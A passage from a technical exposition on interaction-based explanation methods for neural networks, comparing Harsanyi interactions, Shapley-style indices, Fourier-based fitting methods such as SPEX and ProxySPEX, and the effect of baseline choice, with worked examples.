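Dhamdhere and colleagues applied the index to a network that scores the sentiment of film reviews. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction that captures the negation accounted for 78% of the total change in output. A less expected interaction was between "A" and "crisp" in a review that opens "A crisp psychological drama". "A" has almost no effect by itself, so it would look irrelevant if each word were scored with everything else masked. But the pair accounted for 48% of the change, which the researchers attributed to "crisp" having more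 effect at the start of a review.

The drawback is that the single scores in a list of singles and pairs come entirely from the masked context, which was the problem that averaging was meant to solve. The pair scores then have to account for the rest of the output. In the eleven-person task, nobody achieves anything alone, so all eleven single scores are 0 and the 55 pairs share the final output of 5.5. Each pair therefore gets +0.1, even though the pair effect is negative in every context except the empty one.

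Tsai and colleagues then raise the penalty for each pair of people from 0.1 to 0.2. The output now climbs to 3 with five or six people present and falls back to 0 with all eleven. Every Shapley-Taylor score, for single people and for pairs, is 0, just as it would be for a task on which nobody has any effect. They built the example to expose this weakness, and its perfect symmetry is unusual. But in any network, the score for a single feature depends only on the context in which all the other features are masked.

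### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues start from a different property of the Shapley value. Suppose that we want to predict the output on every masked sample by adding up one score for each variable present. No set of scores will usually get all $2^n$ outputs right, but the Shapley values have the smallest squared error under a certain weighting of the samples. Faith-Shap keeps the weighting and allows scores for all sets of up to $k$ variables. Its scores $E(T)$ minimize

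$$\sum_{S \subseteq N} \mu(S) \Bigl( v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le k} E(T) \Bigr)^2, \qquad \mu(S) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the fully masked and the complete input, so the prediction must be exact on both, which makes the scores add up. Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only index that satisfies all four Shapley axioms and is a best fit of this kind under some weighting. The best-fit requirement replaces the recursive and interaction distribution axioms.

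In terms of Harsanyi interactions, the solution is

$$E(S) = I(S) + (-1)^{k-|S|}\, \frac{|S|}{k+|S|} \binom{k}{|S|} \sum_{\substack{T \supset S \\ |T| > k}} \frac{\binom{|T|-1}{k}}{\binom{|T|+k-1}{k+|S|}}\, I(T).$$

This becomes much simpler at maximum order 2. An interaction among $t \ge 3$ variables adds $6/(t(t+1))$ of its size to each pair of those variables and subtracts $2(t-2)/(t(t+1))$ of its size from each single variable. For $t = 3$, these fractions are 1/2 and 1/6. In the example, $I(abc) = 3$ therefore adds 1.5 to every pair and subtracts 0.5 from every variable. The pairs $ab$, $ac$ and $bc$ score 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ score 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5.

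We can check that this is the best fit without the formula. A prediction built only from single and pair scores has no triple effect, so with its ends fixed at 0 and 6, its outputs for the three pairs must exceed its outputs for the three single variables by 6 in total. The true outputs sum to 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 for the pairs and 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 for the single variables, a difference of only 3, so the prediction's errors must add the other 3. All six samples have the same weight when $n = 3$, so the squared error is smallest when each single output is 0.5 too low and each pair output is 0.5 too high. Shapley-Taylor scores, used as a prediction in the same way, give the correct single outputs but make each pair output too high by 1. Their squared error is 3, compared with 1.5 for Faith-Shap.

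On the eleven-person task, Faith-Shap gives each person about 0.95 and each pair −0.09. These values approximate the task closely once a few people are present, but poorly for one person alone. Tsai and colleagues also tried the index on a BERT model they had trained to classify film reviews. In "I have Never forgot this movie", "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but their pair score was +0.818, the largest in the sentence.

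The individual scores become harder to interpret. Variable $b$ in the example never lowers the output, yet it scores −0.5. This score corrects for pair scores that are too large on small samples, so we can interpret it only together with them. It also changes with the maximum order included in the list. At order 1, $b$ scores 2, its Shapley value. At order 2 it scores −0.5, and at order 3 it scores 0. A reader who saw only one of these lists could think that $b$ by itself helps, hurts or does nothing, depending on the list.

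### Where the indices agree

In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) repair the Shapley interaction index instead of replacing it. Their n-Shapley values keep its scores at the maximum order and correct the lower-order scores so that all the scores add up to the right total. When the maximum order is 2, the correction subtracts half of each pair's score from the individual score of each feature in the pair. For $a$ this gives 3 − (3.5 + 1.5)/2 = 0.5. The corrections at higher orders use the Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence in number theory. As the maximum order rises from 1 to $n$, the n-Shapley values change step by step from the Shapley values to the Harsanyi interactions.

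Here are the scores for the three-variable example at maximum order 2:

| Index | a | b | c | ab | ac | bc | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| n-Shapley values | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values are equal here only because no interaction involves more than three variables. An interaction among four variables adds 3/10 of its size to each pair's score under Faith-Shap and 1/3 under n-Shapley values.

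Bordt and von Luxburg prove that Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values all equal the Harsanyi interactions when no interaction is larger than the maximum order. The three therefore differ only in how they handle larger interactions. Kim and Lee (2026), whose method *TT-FSI* computes Faith-Shap exactly for up to 20 variables, count exact recovery of functions without larger interactions as an advantage of Faith-Shap, but the other two recover them as well. Faith-Shap's real advantage is a smaller weighted error when larger interactions exist.

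All four rows of the table give $a$ and $c$ a positive pair score, although $I(ac) = 0$. The score comes entirely from $I(abc) = 3$. A list that stops at pairs has no entry for the triple, so the triple's effect goes to the remaining sets, including $ac$. The score reflects a real interaction, because when $b$ is present, as it is in the actual input, $a$ and $c$ together add 3 more than they add separately. But the score doesn't show that this effect depends on $b$. Two variables that together add 1.5 more than they add separately, whatever else is present, would have the same Shapley interaction index as $a$ and $c$.

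### Averaging over contexts of one size

Averaging over all contexts can cancel a joint effect. Dhamdhere and colleagues use the example of a majority vote, where the output is 1 if at least two of three variables are present. For any pair, the joint effect is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 with the remaining variable masked and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 with it present, so the Shapley interaction index is 0 for every pair. They regard this as a fault, because a majority requires at least two variables. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair 1/3. Faith-Shap at maximum order 2 also gives every pair 0, and it gives each variable 1/3, as if each one separately added 1/3 to the output.

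One way to keep the two effects apart is to average only over contexts of the same size. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, define the multi-order interaction of two variables as

$$I^{(m)}(i,j) = \text{the mean of } \Delta_{ij} v(T) \text{ over all } T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\} \text{ with } |T| = m.$$

In the majority vote, $I^{(0)} = 1$ and $I^{(1)} = -1$ for every pair. In the three-variable example, these values are 2 and 5 for $ab$, and 0 and 3 for $ac$. In the eleven-person task, every pair has the values 1.9, −1.1 and then −0.1 eight times. Their mean is 0, which is the pair's Shapley interaction index.

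This is true in general. There are $\binom{n-2}{m}$ contexts of size $m$, and the Shapley interaction index gives each of them the weight

$$\frac{m!\,(n-2-m)!}{(n-1)!} = \frac{1}{n-1} \binom{n-2}{m}^{-1}.$$

Together the contexts of one size have a weight of $1/(n-1)$, whatever the size. The possible sizes run from 0 to $n-2$, so there are $n-1$ of them, and

$$I_{\text{Sh}}(ij) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{m=0}^{n-2} I^{(m)}(i,j).$$

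At maximum order 2, the pair scores of Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap are also weighted means of the $I^{(m)}$. The formulas in Tsai and colleagues give these weights for ten variables:

| Context size m | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Shapley-Taylor | 20.0% | 15.6% | 11.1% | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| Faith-Shap | 5.5% | 12.7% | 15.2% | 12.7% | 5.5% |

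The last column is the context in which all eight other variables are present, as they are in the real input. None of the indices gives it much weight, and Shapley-Taylor gives it one-ninth of the weight it gives the context in which all eight are masked. Averaging only partly addresses the objection that masked inputs are unrealistic, because most of the average comes from inputs with several variables missing. A researcher who cares only about the real input could use $I^{(n-2)}$ alone, which is 5 for $ab$ in the three-variable example and −0.1 for any two of the eleven people.

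Zhang and colleagues also show that the output is the sum of each variable's effect alone and the weighted multi-order interactions of all pairs. The weights are those of the Shapley-Taylor index at maximum order 2, so the decomposition is that index with each pair's score split by context size.

Deng and colleagues call $m$ the order of the interaction, although it is the number of other variables in the context. In the sense used for Harsanyi interactions, $I^{(m)}(i,j)$ always has order 2. Deng and colleagues state that "low-order" and "high-order" interactions in their paper refer to the same pair in small and large contexts, rather than different pairs. A Harsanyi interaction of order 2, with everything else masked, is an interaction of order 0 in their terminology.

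The two kinds of order are related, but a large value in a large context doesn't imply an interaction among many variables. By the recursion property, a pair's effect in a context of eight variables is a sum of 256 Harsanyi interactions, and $I(ij)$ is always one of them. So if two words have a joint effect of 2 that no other word influences, $I^{(m)}$ is 2 at every context size.

Zhang and colleagues therefore define a purified version, $J^{(p)}(i,j)$, which is the mean Harsanyi interaction of $i$ and $j$ with exactly $p$ other variables. The two versions satisfy

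$$I^{(m)}(i,j) = \sum_{p=0}^{m} \binom{m}{p} J^{(p)}(i,j).$$

For the two words with a constant joint effect, $J^{(0)}$ is 2 and all the others are 0. Because of the binomial coefficients, small interactions can also add up to a large average. If every set made of $i$, $j$ and one other variable has a Harsanyi interaction of 0.5, and all other sets that contain the pair have none, then $I^{(m)}$ is $0.5m$. It reaches 4 with eight variables in the context, although each of these interactions involves only three variables. So when a study of a trained network plots the strength of $I^{(m)}$ against $m$, the plot can be high at large $m$ even if no large set of variables acts as a unit.

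## Third view: fit a compact function to the masked outputs

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, fit a function with few terms to some of the masked outputs and treat its terms as the interactions. They then check how well the function predicts the outputs on other masks. Accurate prediction is not guaranteed, whereas Harsanyi interactions match any table of outputs, even random numbers, and Shapley-style indices satisfy their axioms for any table, so neither property shows that the scores describe a particular network well. On this view, predicting outputs matters more than satisfying axioms. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) finds that estimated Shapley values predict poorly and calls this unsurprising, since the values only have to add up to the output on the unmasked input.

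Their measure of prediction is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \bigl(v(S) - \hat v(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_S \bigl(v(S) - \bar v\bigr)^2},$$

where $\hat v(S)$ is the predicted output and $\bar v$ is the mean output. A perfect prediction scores 1, guessing the mean every time scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

Faith-Shap also computes a best fit, but it needs a score for every set up to the maximum order. A text of 1,000 words has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. The Berkeley methods find the important sets without listing every set.

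### The Fourier representation

These methods write the output as a sum of terms that switch sign instead of switching on and off. The term for a set $T$ has a plus sign if an even number of its variables is masked, and a minus sign if the number is odd:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|T \setminus S|} F(T), \qquad F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|T \setminus S|}\, v(S).$$

Some papers count the kept variables instead, which reverses the sign of $F(T)$ for sets of odd size.

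Take "green hand", where the output is 4 with both words present and 0 otherwise. Only one of the four outputs is non-zero, and nothing is masked in it, so it enters every Fourier coefficient with a plus sign. Each coefficient is therefore 4/4 = 1:

| Set | empty set | green | hand | green, hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Fourier coefficient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

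With "green" masked, the Fourier terms sum to 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, as they should. So one Harsanyi interaction becomes four Fourier terms. A single Fourier term can also become several Harsanyi interactions. If the output is 1 when both or neither of two words are masked, and −1 when only one is, the function has one Fourier term, but its Harsanyi form has a constant of 1, an interaction of −2 for each word, and an interaction of 4 for the pair.

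Fourier coefficients are related to the averages in Shapley-style indices. Multiplying $F(T)$ by $2^{|T|}$ gives the mean joint effect of $T$ over all contexts, called the Banzhaf interaction index. In the earlier three-variable example, $F(ab)$ is 7/8, so the pair's Banzhaf score is 4 × 7/8 = 3.5, the same as its Shapley interaction index. With more variables the two can differ, because the Banzhaf index gives equal weight to every context, while the Shapley index gives equal weight to every context size. Medium-sized contexts therefore get the most weight in the Banzhaf index, since there are more of them. With eight other variables, 70 of the 256 contexts contain exactly four.

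Kang and colleagues chose this representation because it copes better with noise. They report that an earlier algorithm, which searched for Harsanyi interactions directly, failed in practice because it amplified small fluctuations in the outputs. Suppose, for example, that ten variables have no interactions above pairs and that each output carries independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The Harsanyi formula estimates a pair's effect from four outputs, so its noise has standard deviation $2\sigma$, while the Fourier formula uses all 1,024 outputs and reduces this to $\sigma/8$. The Fourier formula loses this advantage for an AND of all ten variables, because both formulas use every output.

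### How SPEX finds the large terms

SPEX assumes that only a few Fourier terms are large and that each involves few variables. It uses masks designed to identify these terms from relatively few runs.

1. **Sort the terms into bins.** SPEX gives each variable a random code of eight bits. It then builds 256 masks, one for each possible string of eight bits, and keeps a variable if its code and the string both have a 1 in an odd number of places. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs yields 256 sums, or bins, and every one of the $2^n$ terms falls into exactly one bin. If 100 terms are large, a given one has a 68% chance of being the only large term in its bin. SPEX repeats the step with three independent sets of codes, which raises the chance of being alone at least once to about 97%.

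2. **Identify the set behind each bin.** SPEX runs the same 256 masks again, but flips a chosen list of variables, masking those it had kept and restoring those it had masked. A term changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped variables, so each list answers one yes-or-no question about the set. To find a single variable among eight, three lists are enough: number the variables from 0 to 7 in binary, and flip those with a 1 in the first digit, then the second, then the third. For sets of up to $t$ variables, SPEX takes about $t \log_2 n$ lists from a BCH code, a type of code that engineers use to correct errors in transmitted messages.

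3. **Tolerate wrong answers.** Small terms in the same bin can make some of the answers wrong. The basic decoder still finds the set if its size plus the number of wrong answers is at most $t$. Kang and colleagues use $t = 5$, so a pair can survive three wrong answers and a set of five can survive none. A more elaborate decoder also tries out corrections to the least certain answers.

4. **Subtract and repeat.** SPEX estimates the term's size from all the repeats and subtracts it from every bin it falls into. This can leave another large term alone in its bin, so the search continues until it finds nothing new.

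For 467 to 973 inputs, there are 50 lists plus the unflipped masks, which makes 3 × 256 × 51 = 39,168 runs, far fewer than the roughly 7 trillion sets of five that 973 variables can form. Doubling the number of inputs adds only five lists, or 3,840 runs. The design is wasteful when there are few inputs. For 11 inputs, it uses 16,128 runs even though there are only 2,048 different masked samples.

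### How well SPEX predicts

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment, and on two question-answering datasets with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The DROP dataset requires counting and arithmetic over a paragraph, and HotpotQA requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The input variables were words, or whole sentences for HotpotQA. They measured $R^2$ on 10,000 random masks per input:

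| Task and input length | SPEX | Faith-Banzhaf | Banzhaf value | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | too slow | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | too slow | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | too slow | 0.53 | −0.31 |

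Faith-Banzhaf is a best fit like Faith-Shap, but weights all masked samples equally. The table shows it at the highest feasible order, which was three for 16–31 sentences and two for 32–63 words. The Banzhaf value and SHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, give one score per variable. LIME, which also fits one weight per variable, did about as well as the Banzhaf value.

SPEX has little or no advantage where an exhaustive fit is feasible, and it does worse on the shorter HotpotQA inputs. It helps mainly on long inputs, where the only competing methods give one score per variable. For the longest reviews, it used an average of 82 terms, far fewer than the number of words, and still predicted better than a model with one weight per word.

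HotpotQA also has human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. The top SPEX interactions contained a higher share of labelled sentences than those of third-order Faith-Banzhaf or Faith-Shap. This shows that SPEX finds relevant sentences, but a pair of labelled sentences gets the top score whether or not the model combines them. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes five tiers of evidence for interpretation methods and lists SPEX among the methods that struggle to meet some of them. Bin Yu also co-authored SPEX.

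### ProxySPEX: trees in place of the network

Tens of thousands of runs per input take a lot of compute for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs by assuming that large terms come in hierarchies, so that if the term for three variables is large, the terms for pairs of those variables tend to be large too. They checked this on 20 inputs each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. When they removed one variable at a time from each set with a large term, the smaller set also had a large term more than 80% of the time on average.

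Some of that hierarchy comes from the Fourier representation itself. "Green hand" has equal Fourier terms for the pair and for each word, so it would score 100%, although its only Harsanyi interaction is the pair. The hierarchy still helps the search because decision trees are good at finding such structures.

ProxySPEX runs the network on randomly masked inputs and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. These are small decision trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, without running the network again, and uses them as estimates of the network's coefficients. At each branching point, it combines the coefficients of the two branches. For each set of variables, the average of the two branches' coefficients becomes the coefficient for that set, and half their difference goes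 to the set with the branching variable added.

For example, a tree for "green hand" first checks whether "green" is present and, if so, whether "hand" is. The lower split leads to 4 or 0, which gives a constant of 2 and a coefficient of 2 for "hand". The upper split combines these with a branch that is always 0. Averaging the two branches gives 1 for the constant and 1 for "hand", and halving their differences gives 1 for "green" and 1 for the pair. These are the four coefficients calculated earlier. ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients of all the trees and keeps only the largest ones. About 200 were enough to preserve the quality of the predictions.

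Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on longer inputs from the three SPEX tasks and on image captions with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. For $n$ inputs, they ran the network between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ times, or about 1,300 to 5,300 times for 100 inputs. On 1,000 test masks per input, ProxySPEX had an $R^2$ roughly 15% to 25% higher than LASSO with one weight per variable. It needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX to reach the same $R^2$, but total time fell only about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP.

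The method does worse when the hierarchy is missing. The fitting procedure chooses each branching variable by how much it improves the prediction at that point. If two variables matter only through whether exactly one of them is masked, neither improves the prediction by itself, so this rule gives no basis for branching on either first. In simulations with large five-variable terms and no smaller ones, the trees predicted poorly.

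Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) raise another problem in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. ProxySPEX returns the trees' interactions, not the network's. Their method, ProxySHAP, calculates the trees' interactions, then uses the same runs to estimate the interactions of the remaining error, $v - \hat v$. Because the indices are linear, the two parts add up to the network's interactions. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP came closer than ProxySPEX to the true Shapley and Banzhaf interactions. But the correction is noisy, and the noise grows quickly with the order of the interaction. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 variables, so for long inputs the scores are still those of the trees.

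### Sampling and tensor networks

Other methods save runs or computing time by making different assumptions. SHAP-IQ, a sampling method by Fumagalli and colleagues, uses each masked output to improve all the scores at once, without assuming that only a few terms are large. This is possible because an output's weight in each score depends only on how many variables the sample keeps and how many of those belong to the scored set. The estimates are correct on average, but halving their typical error takes about four times as many runs.

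In tests with 14 variables, SHAP-IQ was more accurate than older sampling methods for the Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor. Weighted regression did better than SHAP-IQ for Faith-Shap on a language model. The largest budget was $2^{14}$ runs, which is also the number of ways to mask 14 variables.

Tensor networks store a huge table of numbers as a product of small tables. Kim and Lee use one for the arithmetic of Faith-Shap, where the weights depend only on the sizes of sets. Their method, TT-FSI, makes no assumption about the neural network being explained, but it needs all $2^n$ masked outputs. With 20 variables, the neural network must be run more than a million times before the calculation, which then takes about 8 seconds. TT-FSI reduces the memory and time needed for the calculation but not the number of runs, and Kim and Lee put its practical limit at about 25 variables.

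Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, fit a tensor network to the model's outputs. They assume that a tensor network can compactly represent the model's behaviour near an input, even if many interactions are non-zero. With 8 to 10 variables, fitting took about 250 runs, and the result could be reused for 100 similar inputs.

If the fitted function is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ on every masked sample, its score for a set of $k$ variables can be wrong by up to $2^k \varepsilon$. On a diabetes dataset, Heidari and colleagues found that the estimated scores were much less accurate for larger sets. The cosine similarity between estimated and exact scores, where 1 means the same pattern, was 0.99 for single variables, 0.64 for pairs and 0.14 for triples.

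### What good predictions leave open

The $R^2$ depends on which masks the researcher tests. Kang et al. and Butler et al. use masks that keep each variable with probability one half. For a text of 1,000 words, almost all of these masks keep between 450 and 550 words. The $R^2$ of 0.71 for long reviews therefore measures how well the fitted function predicts outputs when about half the words are missing, and gives little evidence of its accuracy on the complete reviews.

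Suppose that ten particular words add 4 to the output, but only when all ten are present. This happens in one in 1,024 random masks. If the outputs otherwise have a variance of 4, a function that misses this effect but predicts everything else perfectly has an $R^2$ of 0.996, even though its prediction for the complete text is wrong by 4.

The choice of masks also affects the comparison with SHAP. SHAP's fit gives most weight to samples with very few or very many variables masked, and such samples rarely occur in the test. The Banzhaf value is a fairer baseline because Kang and colleagues fitted it to the same kind of masks they used for testing.

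Both groups also tested inputs closer to the original by starting from the complete input and masking only the few variables that each fitted function ranked most influential. On long inputs, masking the variables SPEX chose changed the output more than masking those chosen by methods that give each variable a single score. ProxySPEX had the same advantage over LASSO. Kang and colleagues also gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct an easy variant of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is already heading away from the people on the track, and the model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in an unimportant last sentence about not having stretched, and deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%.

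Even perfect predictions don't show which interactions are present. Qin and colleagues report that the largest 3% to 5% of AND and OR interactions reproduce a language model's outputs on all masked samples with little error. They extracted the interactions from those same outputs, so this tests fit rather than prediction on new masks. Still, it shows that a short list of interactions in a different representation can also describe such outputs well.

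For "green hand", the Harsanyi and Fourier functions agree on every mask, so further runs cannot help us choose between them. The Harsanyi list gives "green" no effect of its own, while the Fourier list gives it a coefficient of 1. Both are correct because adding "green" changes nothing when "hand" is masked, but raises the output by 2 on average across the two cases, "hand" masked and "hand" present.

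## How a change of baseline changes the interactions

Harsanyi interactions, Shapley-style indices and fitted functions are all computed from the outputs $v(S)$, so changing the baseline can change the scores in all three. Functions of two or three variables are small enough that we can trace the change exactly.

### A product of two variables

Fumagalli and colleagues work through the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \beta_{12}\, x_1 x_2.$$

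In the alternating sum for the pair, the terms with $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ cancel. Only the products remain:

$$I(12) = \beta_{12}\,(x_1 x_2 - x_1 b_2 - b_1 x_2 + b_1 b_2) = \beta_{12}\,(x_1 - b_1)(x_2 - b_2).$$

The effect of $x_1$ alone is $(x_1 - b_1)(\beta_1 + \beta_{12} b_2)$, so it depends on the baseline of the other variable too. Suppose that all three coefficients are 1 and the input is (2, 2), where the output is 8:

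| Baseline | Output with both masked | I(1) | I(2) | I(12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | −1 | 8 | −2 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Every row adds up to 8, so universal matching holds for all five baselines and we can't use it to choose between them. The interaction is positive, zero or negative depending on the row. But if $\beta_{12}$ were 0, the interaction would be 0 in every row, because a fixed baseline cannot create an interaction between variables whose effects add up.

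The effect of the baseline is easy to overlook in examples where kept variables equal 1 and masked ones equal 0. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) uses these values for the function $2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_1 x_3 - 15$, and the effects are the coefficients: 2 for $x_1$, −3 for $x_2$ and 1 for the pair $x_1, x_3$. If we change the baseline from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 2), the pair still gets 1, but $x_1$ gets −4 and $x_3$, which had no effect of its own before, gets −2.

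The other two views depend on the baseline in the same way. With two variables, the empty set is the only context for the pair, so the Shapley interaction index, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all equal the Harsanyi interaction in the table. The pair's Fourier coefficient is a quarter of that value.

With more variables, averaging over contexts doesn't remove the dependence on the baseline. Take $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1). If every baseline value is 0, the joint effect of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0 with $x_3$ masked and 1 with $x_3$ present, so their Shapley interaction index is 0.5. If every baseline value is −1, the two effects are −4 and 4, and the index is 0. Even with $x_3$ present, the effect changes from 1 to 4, because measuring it still requires masking $x_1$ and $x_2$.

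The baseline also affects whether Harsanyi interactions or Fourier terms give the shorter description of a model. With baseline 0, the product x₁x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1) has one Harsanyi interaction of size 1 and eight Fourier terms of size 1/8. With baseline −1, masking any variable flips the sign of the output, so one Fourier term reproduces the outputs for all eight masks. The Harsanyi form then has eight interactions: a constant of −1, 2 for each variable, −4 for each pair and 8 for the triple.

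A fitted function can predict perfectly with either baseline. The researcher computes its $R^2$ on inputs masked with the same baseline used for the fit, so a high $R^2$ is no evidence that the baseline was a good choice.

### Variables that already equal their baseline

In the third row of the table, $x_1$ already equals its baseline, so masking it changes nothing and every set that contains it has an effect of 0. Likewise, a black image patch can't have a measured interaction if the baseline is black, and a feature in tabular data can't have one if its value is the average and the baseline is also the average.

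This matters when a low value is itself informative. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, test baselines on artificial functions of variables that are 0 or 1. One of these functions contains the term

$$\text{sigmoid}(3x_1 x_2 - 3x_3 - 1.5),$$

where the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The term exceeds one half only if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and $x_3$ is 0. At that input, a baseline of 0 for every variable gives a single interaction, 0.64 for the pair $x_1, x_2$. Variable $x_3$ gets nothing, although changing it to 1 would lower the output from 0.82 to 0.18.

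Ren and colleagues instead give $x_3$ a baseline of 1, because that value switches the pattern off. The effects are then 0.46 for all three variables together, 0.17 for the pair $x_1, x_2$ and 0.17 for $x_3$ alone. This list is longer than the one without $x_3$, so the shortest list of interactions doesn't always include every variable the function uses.

### How one interaction becomes many

The same paper shows how a different baseline can split one interaction into several. Its example is

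$$f = w\,(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$$

at the input $x_p = 3$, $x_q = 4$, where the output is $w$. If the baseline is (2, 3), masking either variable makes one bracket zero, and only the complete input gives a non-zero output. The baseline (1, 1) makes neither bracket zero:

| Baseline | Constant | I(p) | I(q) | I(pq) | Shapley value of p | Shapley value of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | w | 0.5w | 0.5w |
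| (1, 1) | 2w | −4w | −3w | 6w | −w | 0 |

The Shapley values add up to the total change in output, which is $w - 0 = w$ with the baseline (2, 3) and $w - 2w = -w$ with (1, 1). So for positive $w$, the same two inputs appear to raise the output with the first baseline and lower it with the second.

Ren and colleagues prove two theorems about this splitting. They consider a product of brackets $(x_j - \delta_j)$, one for each variable in a set $S$, multiplied by a constant $w$. They call $\delta_j$ the correct baseline for variable $j$ because it makes the whole product zero. If $m'$ of the baselines are wrong, the theorems state that:

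- the product has at most $2^{m'}$ effects, and
- up to $\binom{m'}{k-|S|+m'}$ of these effects have order $k$.

The reason is easier to see if we split each bracket in two:

$$x_j - \delta_j = (x_j - b_j) + (b_j - \delta_j).$$

Masking variable $j$ sets $x_j - b_j$ to zero but leaves $b_j - \delta_j$ unchanged. With a correct baseline, $b_j - \delta_j$ is zero, so the bracket has only one part. With a wrong baseline, both parts can be non-zero. Multiplying out the brackets then gives $2^{m'}$ terms, because each variable with a wrong baseline contributes one of its two parts to each term. In the example, the brackets split into $2 - 1$ and $3 - 2$. Their products are 6, −4, −3 and 2, and multiplying each by $w$ gives the second row of the table. There can be fewer than $2^{m'}$ effects because some terms are zero when a variable's input value equals its baseline.

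When some baselines are wrong, an interaction can split into several effects. Each effect contains all the interaction's variables with correct baselines, plus none, some or all of those with wrong ones. If three of five baselines are wrong, the fifth-order interaction can turn into one effect of order 2, three of order 3, three of order 4 and one of order 5.

If all the baselines are wrong, the original interaction can almost disappear. Ren and colleagues try the product of five variables, each equal to 1. With a baseline of 0, the product has one interaction, of order 5 and size 1. With a baseline of 0.5, it has 32 effects of size 1/32, counting the constant, so the fifth-order interaction accounts for about 3% of the total. Any count of a network's low-order and high-order interactions therefore depends on the baseline as well as the network.

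The word "wrong" relies on knowing the formula, and on its being a single product. The earlier function can also be written as

$$f = w\,x_p x_q - 3w\,x_p - 2w\,x_q + 6w.$$

Someone who saw $(x_1 - 2)(x_2 - 3)$ only in its expanded form, $x_1x_2 - 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 6$, would see a product and two separate effects, and would have little reason to think that 2 and 3 represent absence. A sum of products may have no correct baseline. In $(x_1 - 2)(x_2 - 3) + (x_1 - 1)(x_3 - 1)$, the baseline for $x_1$ must be 2 to switch off the first product but 1 to switch off the second, so any choice will generally leave an extra effect from at least one of them.

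### Bends in a ReLU network

Networks are not usually simple products. For any smooth function of two variables, the pair's interaction is

$$I(12) = \int_{b_1}^{x_1}\!\int_{b_2}^{x_2} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial t_1\, \partial t_2}\; dt_2\, dt_1.$$

The mixed second derivative measures how quickly the slope in one variable changes as the other variable changes. The interaction is the integral of this derivative over the rectangle whose opposite corners are the input and the baseline. Moving the baseline changes the rectangle, which can change the interaction. If either variable equals its baseline value, the rectangle has no area and the interaction is 0.

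*SAILS* (2026), a method for analysing interactions in regression models, defines interactions without a baseline. It counts two variables as interacting if the square of the function's mixed partial derivative with respect to them, averaged over the data, is above zero. This test detects whether a smooth function combines the two variables non-additively anywhere, but it doesn't measure how much the combination contributed to a particular output.

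Many networks use the ReLU operation, which makes their output a patchwork of flat pieces joined at sharp bends. The mixed derivative is zero on every piece and doesn't exist at the bends, so all the interaction comes from the bends. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

at the input (1, 1). The output is 0 on one side of the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and rises steadily on the other.

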